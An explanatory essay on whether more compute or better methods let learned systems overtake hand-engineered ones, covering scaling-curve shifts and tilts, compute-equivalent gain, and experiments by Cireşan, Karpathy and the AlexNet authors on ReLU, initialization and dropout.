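# More Compute or Better Methods: What Carried Learned Systems Past Hand-Built Ones

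## What is the difference between moving along a scaling curve and shifting it?

During the 2010s, programs that learn from examples overtook programs that experts had designed by hand in image recognition, speech recognition, machine translation and the board game Go. The two main explanations are that the learning methods were already good enough and only lacked computing power, and that people first had to invent better methods. A scaling curve, which plots a method's error against the computation used to train it, separates these explanations in principle. Training with more computation moves a method along its curve, while switching to a better method shifts the curve.

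Training a neural network means feeding examples to a program with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing those numbers slightly after each batch to reduce the program's errors. This work is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A crossover is the point at which a learned system first outperforms the best hand-engineered one on a task. One occurred in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs had five guesses at the category of each photograph. *Deep Image* (2015) reports that a neural network now known as AlexNet failed on 16.4% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

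We can't tell from that contest alone which explanation is right, because the winning entry combined more compute with a new method. The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), describes a runner-up that used simple classifiers on top of Fisher vectors, a hand-designed statistical summary of image features. The winning network had 60 million parameters and ran on graphics processors, which made a large amount of compute practical. It also used dropout, a new technique that switches off random parts of the network during training.

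### The power law

For one fixed method, error usually falls with compute in a regular way, which researchers describe with a power law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is the compute used for training, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the system's predictions are (on some tasks it is the error rate). E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A is the height of the curve, measured as the part of the loss above E at C = 1, so its value depends on the unit of compute. The exponent α sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows.

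Subtract E from both sides and take logarithms, and the formula becomes

log(L − E) = log A − α·log C

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable loss by 10^(−α). With α = 0.1 that factor is 0.79, so each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the removable loss that remains.

Leaving E in bends the line and gives a misleading slope. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives an example from the Chinchilla study, a widely used 2022 measurement of how language models scale. For the same models, the exponent is about 0.15 on L − E but about 0.05 when a power law is fitted to the total loss. The slope of the total loss is α multiplied by (L − E)/L, so if about a third of the loss lies above the floor, 0.15 becomes 0.05. Researchers estimate E from the bend in the curve because they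 can't observe it directly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, list published values for language data from 1.68 to 2.01. They use 1.9 and find that other reasonable choices change their exponents little.

The power law also has a limited range. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech on increasing amounts of data. With fewer than roughly 25 images per class, their image classifiers did no better than guessing. Above that, the power law held. They expect it to end at an error floor caused by ambiguous or mislabelled examples, though none of their real applications had reached it. Their curves measure error against data, not compute, so their exponents do not apply directly to compute curves, but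 the shape is the same.

### Four ways to a lower error

*Moving along the curve* means raising C while A, α and E stay fixed. To stay on the curve, the model and its training data have to grow together. Hestness and colleagues found that a speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, similarly describe scaling up an old model as adding compute, the extra parameters and data that go with it, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

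*Shifting the curve* means changing the method so that A falls while α stays the same. On logarithmic axes, the line drops without changing its slope. This is equivalent to moving the line left, because multiplying compute by a factor s has the same effect as multiplying A by s^(−α). A shift therefore reduces the compute needed to reach a given error by the same factor at every scale. Hestness and colleagues saw this when they replaced one optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) with another in a character-level language model. The error fell by about 5% throughout, and the exponents were nearly the same, at 0.094 and 0.095.

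*Tilting the curve* means raising α. The lines then diverge, so the saving grows with the budget. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) compares several altered language models with a standard one. A deeper version needed 1.08 times less compute than the standard model at every budget, which is a shift. A version that adds layers partway through training needed 1.30 times less at 10^18 FLOP and 1.55 times less at 10^20, which is a tilt.

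*Raising the ceiling* means lowering E. A ceiling is the level of performance at which adding compute to a fixed method stops improving it, and it appears as a floor on a plot of error. Part of E comes from the data and no method can remove it, but another part can come from the method. For example, a translation program that looks at one word at a time cannot resolve a word whose meaning depends on the rest of the sentence, however much compute it uses. A change that lifts such a limit is an *enabling invention*, meaning that extra compute would have brought little or no improvement without it.

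Researchers disagree about how common tilts are. Hestness and colleagues found none; better designs lowered their curves without changing the slopes. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of present language models, so near-term improvement has to come from the coefficients, that is, from shifts. By contrast, Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, raised an exponent from about 0.12 to 0.31 by changing the optimizer, but they used a simplified mathematical model of learning and leave open whether the effect survives in large language models. Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence of tilts, though they too consider shifts more common. Their result also depends on careful tuning. One altered design lost its advantage in slope when they trained it with settings suited to the standard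 model. A study that skips this tuning can miss a tilt, which is some reason to read the older null results cautiously.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing a new method with an old one requires a common unit, because an improvement of two percentage points may be trivial on one task and very hard on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use training compute as that unit. Their procedure is to train each method as well as possible with the same compute C, then estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would have matched the new one's performance. The ratio C′/C is the *compute-equivalent gain*, so if the old method would need five times the compute to catch up, the gain is 5.

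If a new method shifts the curve by dividing A by a factor r, the gain is r^(1/α). When α is small, even a modest reduction in error can produce a large gain. With α = 0.1, for example, a method that cuts the removable error by 10% at every budget has a gain of (1/0.9)^10, or about 2.9, which means the old method would need nearly three times the compute to match it.

Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute that is constant for a shift and rises for a tilt. Where the old method has hit its ceiling, the gain may not exist, since no amount of compute would let the old method catch up. In practice, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), one measurement is enough for a gain already known to be scale-invariant, but a scale-dependent gain requires measurements at many compute budgets.

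The number also depends on the task. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on human demonstrations and preferences, at more than 3,900 for following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tests, and nothing on many others. The gain from an invention is therefore defined only for a particular task and relative to a particular older method.

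### A worked crossover

Suppose a hand-built system has a 25% error rate and does not improve. A learned method has an error rate of 40% × C^(−0.1), where C is measured in units of today's budget and E is set to zero for simplicity. Today C is 1, so the learned method has a 40% error rate and does worse than the hand-built system.

To match the hand-built system, the learned system needs C^0.1 = 40/25 = 1.6, so C = 1.6^10, or about 110. It can get there with 110 times today's compute and no new ideas, with a 110-fold shift of the curve at today's compute, or with any combination whose product is 110, such as 11 times the compute and a 10-fold shift. Hernandez and Brown call this product of physical compute and efficiency gain *effective compute*.

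If hardware doubles in performance every two years and spending stays constant, the routes take different amounts of time:

| Route | Compute | Shift | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 110-fold | none | 13.6 years |
| Mixed | 11-fold | 10-fold | 6.9 years, if the invention comes by then |
| Invention alone | none | 110-fold | whenever someone finds it |

The 11-fold step is close to the improvement in hardware over this period. Hernandez and Brown put the gain from Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, at 11-fold between 2012 and 2019. But the assumption of constant spending is unrealistic. Hernandez and Brown also cite an estimate that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, mostly because developers bought more chips and ran them in parallel. At the 4.1-fold yearly growth that Gundlach and colleagues quote for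 notable models, compute grows 110-fold in a little over three years.

The figure of 110 is also sensitive to both the exponent and the error floor. With an exponent of 0.2, the crossover needs only about 10 times the compute, and with 0.05 it needs about 12,000 times. If more compute can't remove 10 of the 40 percentage points of error, the error is 10% + 30% × C^(−0.1), and the crossover needs 2^10, or 1,024, times the compute. If it can't remove 26 points, no amount of compute is enough. The claim that an old method "only needed more compute" is therefore a claim about the exponent α and the floor E, which are both hard to estimate from a few small training runs.

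The example also favors the learned method by assuming that the hand-built system never improves. In ImageNet, Fisher-vector entries kept developing over the contest's first five years. When the hand-built system improves, the learned method needs more compute or invention to overtake it.

### Compute or invention?

On the mixed route, the crossover required both more compute and the invention that produced the 10-fold shift, so neither can take full credit. With 11 times the compute but no shift, the learned method would have had an error of 31.5%. With the shift but no extra compute, its error would have been 31.8%. Both are worse than the hand-built method's 25%.

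Percentage points are of little use for dividing the credit between compute and the shift, because the result depends on which is counted first. If compute is first, it accounts for 8.5 points of the drop in error and the shift for 6.5. If the shift is first, it accounts for 8.2 points and compute for 6.8. The first factor gets more credit because there is more error left to remove. Logarithms give the same split in either order, 51% for compute and 49% for the shift, but this is a convention for dividing a product and does not mean that compute alone would have brought the learned method halfway to winning.

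The answer also depends on the hand-built system's error rate. If it had been 35%, the learned method would have needed only a 3.8-fold improvement in effective compute. Either the 11-fold growth in compute or the 10-fold shift would have been enough by itself, so neither was necessary. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes the same problem in real image classifiers. Better algorithms look unimportant when the threshold is easy, because early models can soon reach it with extra compute, but they explain almost all of the gain when the threshold is hard, because early models might need arbitrary amounts of compute to reach it. The choice of threshold alone can change estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress about tenfold.

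A shift in the scaling curve multiplies with added compute, but the gains from several inventions need not multiply with each other. Gundlach and colleagues measured four updates to an early version of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold improvement, but the four updates together gave only 1.33-fold. Combining the gains that each inventor reported therefore tends to overstate what invention contributed.

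Two narrower questions have answers: how well the old method would have performed with the new compute, and how well the new method would have performed with the old.

Researchers can test whether an old design would catch up with a newer one by training it on a later budget and letting its size and data grow. When that is too expensive, they can fit a curve to smaller runs and extend it, though the old design may hit a ceiling that the smaller runs don't show. Hernandez and Brown suggest that a DQN, an early game-playing network, could easily have needed 1,000 times the compute or more to reach the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go. Their figure is a guess at a definite quantity, not a measurement. They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute, but dropped the idea because nobody can observe the answer.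 Such a team would have started inventing new methods, so a workable version of the question has to hold the method fixed.

Testing a new method against an old result takes relatively little compute, because old budgets are small by present standards. A researcher can train the new design on the old budget or look for the smallest budget at which it matches the old result. Hernandez and Brown did the latter and found that the compute needed to reach AlexNet-level accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

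If the invention was a pure shift, both questions give the same compute-equivalent gain. If it was a tilt, the answers differ, and a test on the old budget understates the gain. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a test that stopped at 10^18 FLOP would show a 1.30-fold improvement for the design that gains layers during training. If the invention raised a ceiling, the new method may show little improvement on the old budget, but no amount of compute would let the old method match what the new one achieves on the new budget.

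## Would the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s have won with more compute alone?

In the 1980s, researchers began to train networks of several layers by backpropagation, an algorithm that traces the error at the output back through the network to find how each weight (the parameter on a connection) should change. By the late 1990s, most machine-learning researchers had given up on it. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the algorithm, gives the explanation that was popular at the time in *The ups and downs of backpropagation*, written with Srivastava and colleagues. Networks with several hidden layers, the layers between input and output, did not learn well unless they were convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detectors at every position in an image. Support vector machines, rival classifiers with one layer of learned weights, worked better and required less expertise.

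In the recorded lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton says that Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet in 1995 that nobody would be using big backpropagation networks by 2005. Vapnik lost, and the networks that won the contests of the 2010s still learned by backpropagation. Either the method had only lacked compute, or someone had fixed it in the meantime.

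### What the participants say

The best-known case for compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of compute. Researchers plan as if their computers will stay the same, so they add their own knowledge of the problem. This helps at first and then stops helping, but search and learning keep improving as compute grows. He finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

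In terms of scaling curves, Sutton claims that hand-built systems have a low ceiling and that learned systems do not. That could be true even if the learning methods of 1989 were far too inefficient to win on any computer built since. He also writes that massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", which allows that new methods mattered too.

Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) and granted that Sutton uses "many good examples". One of them, computer vision, fits Sutton's thesis poorly. Sutton says that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain invariances. But convolution builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. That is human knowledge about space and symmetry, which Sutton elsewhere tells researchers to leave out. Yann LeCun's networks already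 used convolution in 1989, however, so this objection doesn't distinguish the old networks from the new ones.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose research group in Switzerland built several of the early winning networks, argues in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) that the recent breakthroughs used algorithms from the last millennium and would have been impossible without faster machines. He estimates that compute has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. He also dates the main ingredients of AlexNet much earlier than most accounts do: rectified linear units (ReLUs, a simple function that each unit applies to its input) to 1969, the basic convolutional design to 1979, and a forerunner of dropout to 1990.

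If all those ideas count as old methods, little besides compute was missing. But it is generous to count a method as available just because it had been published. A researcher in 1990 with a much faster computer would probably have run the networks that people used in 1990, which did not normally contain ReLUs or dropout. The strongest evidence against compute alone comes from Schmidhuber's own student Sepp Hochreiter, who showed in 1991, under his supervision, that in typical deep networks the error signal either shrinks rapidly or grows out of bounds as it travels back through the layers, and that learning fails in both cases. Schmidhuber acknowledges that writing a history of his own field that features his own team prominently can look like a conflict of interest.

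Hinton's explanation mixes both kinds of cause. In slides from 2015, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, he lists four things that were wrong with backpropagation in 1986:

- The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
- The computers were millions of times too slow.
- Researchers initialized the weights "in a stupid way".
- They used the wrong non-linearity, the function that each unit applies to its summed input.

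More compute solves the problem of slow computers and makes larger datasets usable, although people still have to collect and label the data. Better starting weights and a better non-linearity are changes of method that require almost no compute, and someone could have made them in 1986.

The earlier course slides give a somewhat different list: computers were thousands of times too slow, datasets were hundreds of times too small, and networks were too small and poorly initialized. The list omits the non-linearity. The hardware figures may differ because the course slides discuss the 1990s. At Schmidhuber's rate, compute became about 2,500 times cheaper between 1995 and 2012, and about 630,000 times cheaper between 1986 and 2015, so both of Hinton's figures roughly match the fall in hardware prices.

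In the recorded lecture, Hinton calls the obstacle "a practical limitation not a theoretical one" and blames small computers and small datasets. But a few minutes earlier he says that the error signals tended to die out because the initial weights were too small, which is a fault in the method. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) also credits both scale and method. It describes AlexNet as basically the kind of network that LeCun's group had been developing for years, and calls graphics processors and large datasets "key enablers". But it also counts ReLUs among the advances that let networks overtake earlier methods of object recognition.

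All these people are explaining their own successes and failures years afterwards. Experiments that change compute or method separately are better evidence.

### Plain networks on graphics cards

The best evidence for compute comes from handwritten digits. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether deep networks trained by backpropagation do not work or only need more training time. They used multilayer perceptrons, the simplest design, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They trained and tested these networks on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of digits, each 28 by 28 pixels.

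Most of their methods were old. The group trained the networks on one image at a time by ordinary backpropagation, starting from small random weights. The networks used an S-shaped non-linearity called the hyperbolic tangent, with constants from a 1998 paper. The group did not use convolution or unsupervised pre-training, which teaches each layer to represent unlabelled images before the network sees any labels. Many researchers at the time considered such pre-training necessary for deep networks.

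The new part was a graphics card that ran the network and its backpropagation 40 times faster than a standard processor. The group trained networks of five sizes:

| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, with 1,000 and 500 units | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3, from 1,500 down to 500 units | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4, from 2,000 down to 500 units | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
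| 5, from 2,500 down to 500 units | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9, with 1,000 units each | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best network misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous records were 0.39% and 0.40%, both from more complicated convolutional networks, and a plain network with one hidden layer of 800 units had reached 0.70% in 2003. The margin over the old record is only four images, so the result is stronger evidence that a plain network could match the complicated ones than that it was better.

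The first four rows are close to a small scaling curve. The method stays the same while the network grows, training takes 4.9 times as long, and the error falls by more than a quarter. Without the graphics card, training the largest of these networks would have taken about half a year on a 2010 processor. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that processors were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST, and at that speed the same run would have taken about ten years. They conclude that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they expect methods that combine the two to prevail.

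The network with nine hidden layers did worse than the one with five, despite taking nearly as long to train. Hochreiter's analysis would predict this, although a difference of nine images between two networks is weak evidence. A rough calculation shows how more compute can overcome the weakening of the error signal at one depth but not at another. Suppose each layer halves the signal. Five layers weaken it 32-fold, and a machine 40 times faster can roughly make up for this by running more training steps. Twenty layers weaken it about a million-fold, which no graphics card of the time could offset.

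The training data had changed as well as the compute. Before each pass through the training set, the group's program slightly deformed every image by rotating, scaling or slanting it and by adding elastic distortions that imitate small, uncontrolled movements of the hand, so the network was rarely trained on the same image twice. The researchers used some knowledge of handwriting to choose the amount of deformation. They rotated or slanted the digits 1 and 7 by at most 7.5 degrees and the others by up to 15, because a tilted 1 can look like a 7.

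Another group introduced the elastic distortions in 2003, so researchers in the 1980s and 1990s did not have them. Cireşan and colleagues credit the deformations with preventing overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and does poorly on new ones. Overfitting is a serious risk for a network with 12 million weights and only 60,000 training images. They report no run of the large networks on undeformed images, so how much the networks would have gained from compute without the deformations is unknown. If they are right about overfitting, the deformations let the networks use extra compute to train on extra examples, when much of it would otherwise have gone into memorizing the same digits.

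### The 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from zip codes, then added later inventions while keeping the network the same size. It had only 9,760 parameters, and its training set had 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on the original workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, a speedup of roughly 3,000 times.

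The reproduction was not exact. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to the old size and drew the same number of examples. He also had to guess some details that the 1989 paper leaves unclear. His version had a test error of 4.09%, compared with 5.00% in the original. He then made these changes, each on top of the ones before:

| Change | Passes through the training set | Test error |
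|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% |
| Modern loss function | 23 | 4.38% |
| Modern optimizer | 23 | 3.59% |
| Images shifted at random by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and ReLU | 80 | 1.59% |

The original network was trained to choose between ten digits by matching target numbers. Karpathy replaced this with cross-entropy, a loss function based on the probability the network gives to the correct digit. The network then got every training image right but did slightly worse on the test images than before, a clear case of overfitting. AdamW, a modern optimizer, helped a little, perhaps partly because its standard settings also discourage large weights.

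The largest improvement came from shifting the images, and the next large one came when Karpathy added dropout and ReLU together. He attributes most of that gain to dropout, because ReLU alone had done little for the original network. All the changes together removed about 60% of the errors.

This comparison holds the size of the network and the set of original images fixed, but not the compute. The final version made 80 passes instead of 23, which in 1989 would have lengthened training from three days to almost twelve. To check whether the extra passes could explain the gain from shifting the images, Karpathy trained the original network for longer and found that it did not improve substantially. The new methods made the additional compute useful, as the deformations probably did for Cireşan and colleagues. In both experiments, much of the success depended on varying the images, which requires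 both more compute and someone to think of the technique.

Karpathy then raised the number of training images from 7,291 to 50,000 and trained the old version for 100 passes, which lowered its error to 2.74%. With the modern changes as well, the error was 1.25%. The old version processed about 30 times as many examples on the larger dataset as in the original run, but it made more errors than the modernized version trained on the small dataset, which processed only about 3.5 times as many as the original run.

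The benefits of data and methods overlap here. More data removed a third of the old network's errors but only about a fifth of the modernized network's, probably because shifted images and dropout had already reduced overfitting, which more data also reduces.

This result doesn't show that methods matter more than compute in general. Karpathy never enlarged the old network, and one with 9,760 parameters can benefit only so much from more training. He ran out of easy improvements and concluded that someone sent back to 1989 with modern knowledge would eventually need a bigger computer. He also seems to have judged each change by its test error, which makes the final figure look slightly better than it should. That can't account for a fall from about 80 mistakes to about 30, but the small rise after the first change may be noise.

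Some modern inventions did not help at this size. Karpathy built a miniature vision transformer, which applies the Transformer design to patches of an image, with roughly as many parameters and operations as the 1989 network, but it did not match the convolutional network. He expected residual connections and normalization layers, two later aids to training, to matter only in much larger models. A test at the scale of 1989 understates the gain from inventions like these.

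Whether a network can use more compute also depends on its size and training procedure. When Karpathy tried an A100, a powerful graphics processor, training became slower because the network was tiny and learned from one image at a time, leaving most of the chip idle. He estimated that processing the whole training set at once would make training about another 100 times faster, but this changes the training procedure. Cireşan and colleagues could keep the old procedure because their largest network had over 1,200 times as many weights as Karpathy's, enough to occupy a graphics card even with a single image.

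### From digits to photographs

Both experiments concern a small and nearly solved task. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) combined several plain networks into a committee, which reduced the error on MNIST only from 0.35% to 0.31%. Many of the remaining errors were on ambiguous digits, and the best single network's second guess was correct for 30 of the 35 digits it misclassified. Erdil and Besiroglu's warning about easy thresholds therefore applies to MNIST.

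Photographs are much harder to classify than handwritten digits, even with the same number of categories. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) trained convolutional networks on graphics processors and reached 0.35% error on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, their error was 19.51%, the best published result at the time. ImageNet had 1,000 categories and 1.2 million training photographs.

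The plain design of 2010 would also have needed far more weights for ImageNet. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so connecting them to 2,500 units takes about 2 million weights. Schmidhuber gives the image size in the 2012 ImageNet contest as 256 by 256 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the same first layer would need about 490 million weights, eight times as many as the whole of AlexNet. Convolution avoids this by using the same few weights at every position in the image. A larger version of LeCun's convolutional design is therefore the old network that would have had a realistic chance on ImageNet.

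There is some evidence that such networks could win real contests with enough compute. Schmidhuber lists four contests that a convolutional network from his group won between May 2011 and September 2012, before AlexNet's victory. They covered Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, image segmentation and cancer detection in medical images. He attributes the breakthrough to much faster training on graphics processors, which also allowed deeper networks. Similarly, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton report that in an earlier period of speech recognition, researchers using special-purpose chips had already made neural networks competitive with the best systems. These examples are more varied than digit recognition, but the vision contests were still narrower than ImageNet.

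The old methods could probably have trained a network as deep as AlexNet. It had seven hidden layers, and Cireşan and colleagues trained nine with ordinary backpropagation, although a convolutional network on photographs might have behaved differently. Overfitting looks like the greater risk. Bending an image of a handwritten 7 can produce a believable new example, but bending a photograph of a poodle can't produce an unfamiliar breed of dog. Researchers had to collect and label more than a million photographs, which faster computers would not have done for them. Even with that many, AlexNet's designers added dropout to keep the network from memorizing its training set.

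A direct test would be to take a convolutional network with the non-linearity, initial weights and training rule of the 1990s, enlarge it to AlexNet's 60 million parameters, and train it on ImageNet without dropout. Researchers would then increase the compute and the network's size together until the error either fell below the hand-designed runner-up's 26.2% or stopped falling. If the error fell below 26.2%, the old method had lacked only compute and labelled data, but if it levelled off above that, at least one of the later inventions was necessary. Karpathy's experiment and the work on MNIST were far too small to show which would happen.

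## What did ReLU, dropout, batch normalization and residual connections each change?

AlexNet combined LeCun's older convolutional design with ReLUs and dropout. Over the next three years, batch normalization and residual connections helped improve image classifiers further. Researchers who developed these methods often compared networks with and without them. Those comparisons help separate changes that reduced the compute needed for training from changes that let networks use compute or data that would otherwise have been wasted.

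### What was new in AlexNet

AlexNet, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer before. Convolution, backpropagation, pooling (summarizing the outputs of neighbouring units in one number) and training on shifted copies of the images were all old techniques. ReLUs and dropout also had forerunners, but had only recently come into use for networks like this one.

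The group trained AlexNet on two GTX 580 graphics cards, with half of the units on each, because the network was too big for one card's 3 gigabytes of memory. Training took five to six days and went through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times. The group expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

The error rate of 16.4% in the 2012 contest came from averaging the predictions of five networks. A single one had an error rate of 18.2%, still eight points better than the hand-designed runner-up. The group also measured what some of the design choices contributed:

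| Change | Fall in error (percentage points, five guesses allowed) |
|---|---|
| Twice as many feature detectors in most convolutional layers, using the second card | 1.2 |
| Local response normalization, which weakens a unit's output when similar units respond strongly | 1.2 |
| Pooling over overlapping regions | 0.3 |
| Averaging five networks | 1.8 |

The second card and the averaging use extra compute, while the other two are changes of method. The group ran most of its experiments on photographs from the 2010 contest, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but all the effects are small next to the eight-point lead. The paper gives no error rate for AlexNet without ReLUs or without dropout, so evidence on their effects has to come from other experiments.

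Depth was important. Removing any one of the middle convolutional layers raised the error rate of the network's first guess by about two percentage points, although each layer held at most 1% of the parameters. Adding layers was therefore a good use of compute, provided that backpropagation could train them.

### ReLU and the vanishing gradient

The error signal that travels back through a network during backpropagation is called the gradient. At each layer, the program multiplies it by the layer's weights and by the slope of the non-linearity. For a chain with one unit per layer, the rule is

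gradient below = w · σ′(s) · gradient above

where w is the weight, s is the unit's summed input and σ′(s) is the slope at that point. The classic non-linearity was the sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which squeezes any input into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is σ(s)·(1 − σ(s)). This is largest at s = 0, where it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If the weights are around 1, each layer shrinks the gradient at least fourfold. Ten layers shrink it by a factor of at least 4^10, or about a million, so the first layers barely change while the last ones learn at a normal pace. Larger weights can offset the shrinkage, but they also push the units towards the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the slope is tiny (0.018 at s = 4). If the weights are large and the units stay in the steep middle part, the gradient grows from layer to layer instead.

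The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is better because its slope reaches 1 at s = 0, which helps explain how Cireşan and colleagues could train nine hidden layers of tanh units. Its slope still falls quickly, to about 0.07 at s = 2.

A ReLU outputs max(0, s), so its slope is 1 for every positive input and 0 for every negative one. The gradient passes through active units without shrinking, however large their inputs are, but an inactive unit passes no gradient back. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) tested whether this hurts training by comparing the ReLU with softplus, a smooth version whose slope never reaches zero. Without pre-training, softplus had a higher error than the ReLU on all four of their image datasets. They suggest that hard zeros do no harm as long as some units in each layer remain active.

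Their main comparison was between ReLU and tanh, with and without unsupervised pre-training. The networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, or two larger layers for the toy photographs:

| Test error | Training images | Tanh | Tanh, pre-trained | ReLU | ReLU, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 50,000 | 1.57% | 1.16% | 1.43% | 1.20% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 52.62% | 50.79% | 50.86% | 49.96% |
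| Distorted characters (NISTP) | 81.9 million | 36.46% | 35.89% | 32.64% | 32.86% |
| Toys on cluttered backgrounds (NORB) | 233,000 | 19.29% | 17.66% | 16.40% | 16.46% |

Without pre-training, networks with ReLU made 3% to 15% fewer errors than networks with tanh. Adding pre-training didn't improve the ReLU networks on the two larger datasets, but it still helped on the two smaller ones, probably because it let the network learn more from the same images. *Deep Learning for AI* calls it an "unexpected and pleasant surprise" that ReLUs made deep networks easy to train without pre-training. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of ReLU, however, because Glorot and colleagues also reversed the sign of half the ReLUs' outputs and added a penalty that encouraged units to stay at zero.

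The AlexNet paper has the more useful measurement for compute. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 until its error rate on the training images fell to 25%. It reached that point six times faster with ReLUs than with tanh, using the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for each version. If the same factor had applied to AlexNet, training with tanh would have taken 30 to 36 days instead of five or six. The researchers write that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

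In this test, ReLU shifted the curve, with a compute-equivalent gain of about six over tanh, the better of the two older functions. The gain measures how fast the network fitted its training images, and its size varied between designs.

Sigmoids could prevent a deep network from learning, not just slow it down. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) tried to train Inception, a deep image classifier, with sigmoids. It never did better than guessing among the 1,000 categories, while the same network with ReLUs reached 72.2% accuracy. For a network this deep, replacing the sigmoid was an enabling invention, unless something else could keep the units out of the sigmoid's flat regions.

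### Better initial weights

The size of the starting weights also determines whether signals fade. Suppose each unit adds up n inputs, and the starting weights are random with mean zero and variance v. Without the non-linearity, each layer multiplies the signal's variance by n·v, so v should be about 1/n to keep the signal the same size.

With 1,000 inputs per unit, this means weights with a standard deviation of about 0.032. If a researcher chooses 0.01 instead, n·v is 0.1, and ten layers shrink the typical signal 100,000-fold. With 0.1, n·v is 10, and the signal grows 100,000-fold, so this one choice can decide whether a deep network learns. The same argument applies to the gradient as it is propagated backward, except that n is then the number of a unit's outgoing connections.

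Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, proposed a rule for setting a network's starting weights, based on how signals and gradients change between layers, and reported "substantially faster convergence". In one of their results, quoted in Fleuret's lecture slides *Parameter initialization*, a tanh network of depth five with the new starting weights had an error rate of 50.47% on a collection of images of simple shapes, compared with 59.47% for a support vector machine. The comparison shows that a deep network with an old non-linearity could beat a support vector machine on these images, but not how much of the nine-point difference came from the starting weights.

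AlexNet used a cruder initialization, with every layer's starting weights drawn at random with a standard deviation of 0.01. In several layers, the biases, which are constants added to each unit's input, started at 1 so that the ReLUs would be active at first. This worked well enough for eight layers of learned weights, but much deeper networks depended more on careful initialization or a substitute for it.

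### Dropout

Unlike ReLUs and better initial weights, which make the training images easier to fit, dropout makes them harder to fit so that the network performs better on new images. Krizhevsky and colleagues point out that a label chosen from 1,000 categories supplies only about 10 bits of information. The labels of AlexNet's training photographs therefore contained about 12 million bits, too few to determine its 60 million parameters without considerable overfitting.

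Each time the network trains on an image, dropout sets the output of each unit in the chosen layers to zero with a probability of one half. The remaining units have to classify the image. A unit therefore can't rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes and has to learn a feature that is useful alongside many different combinations of units. After training, all units are active, and the program multiplies their outputs by 0.5 so that the next layer receives signals of about the same size as in training.

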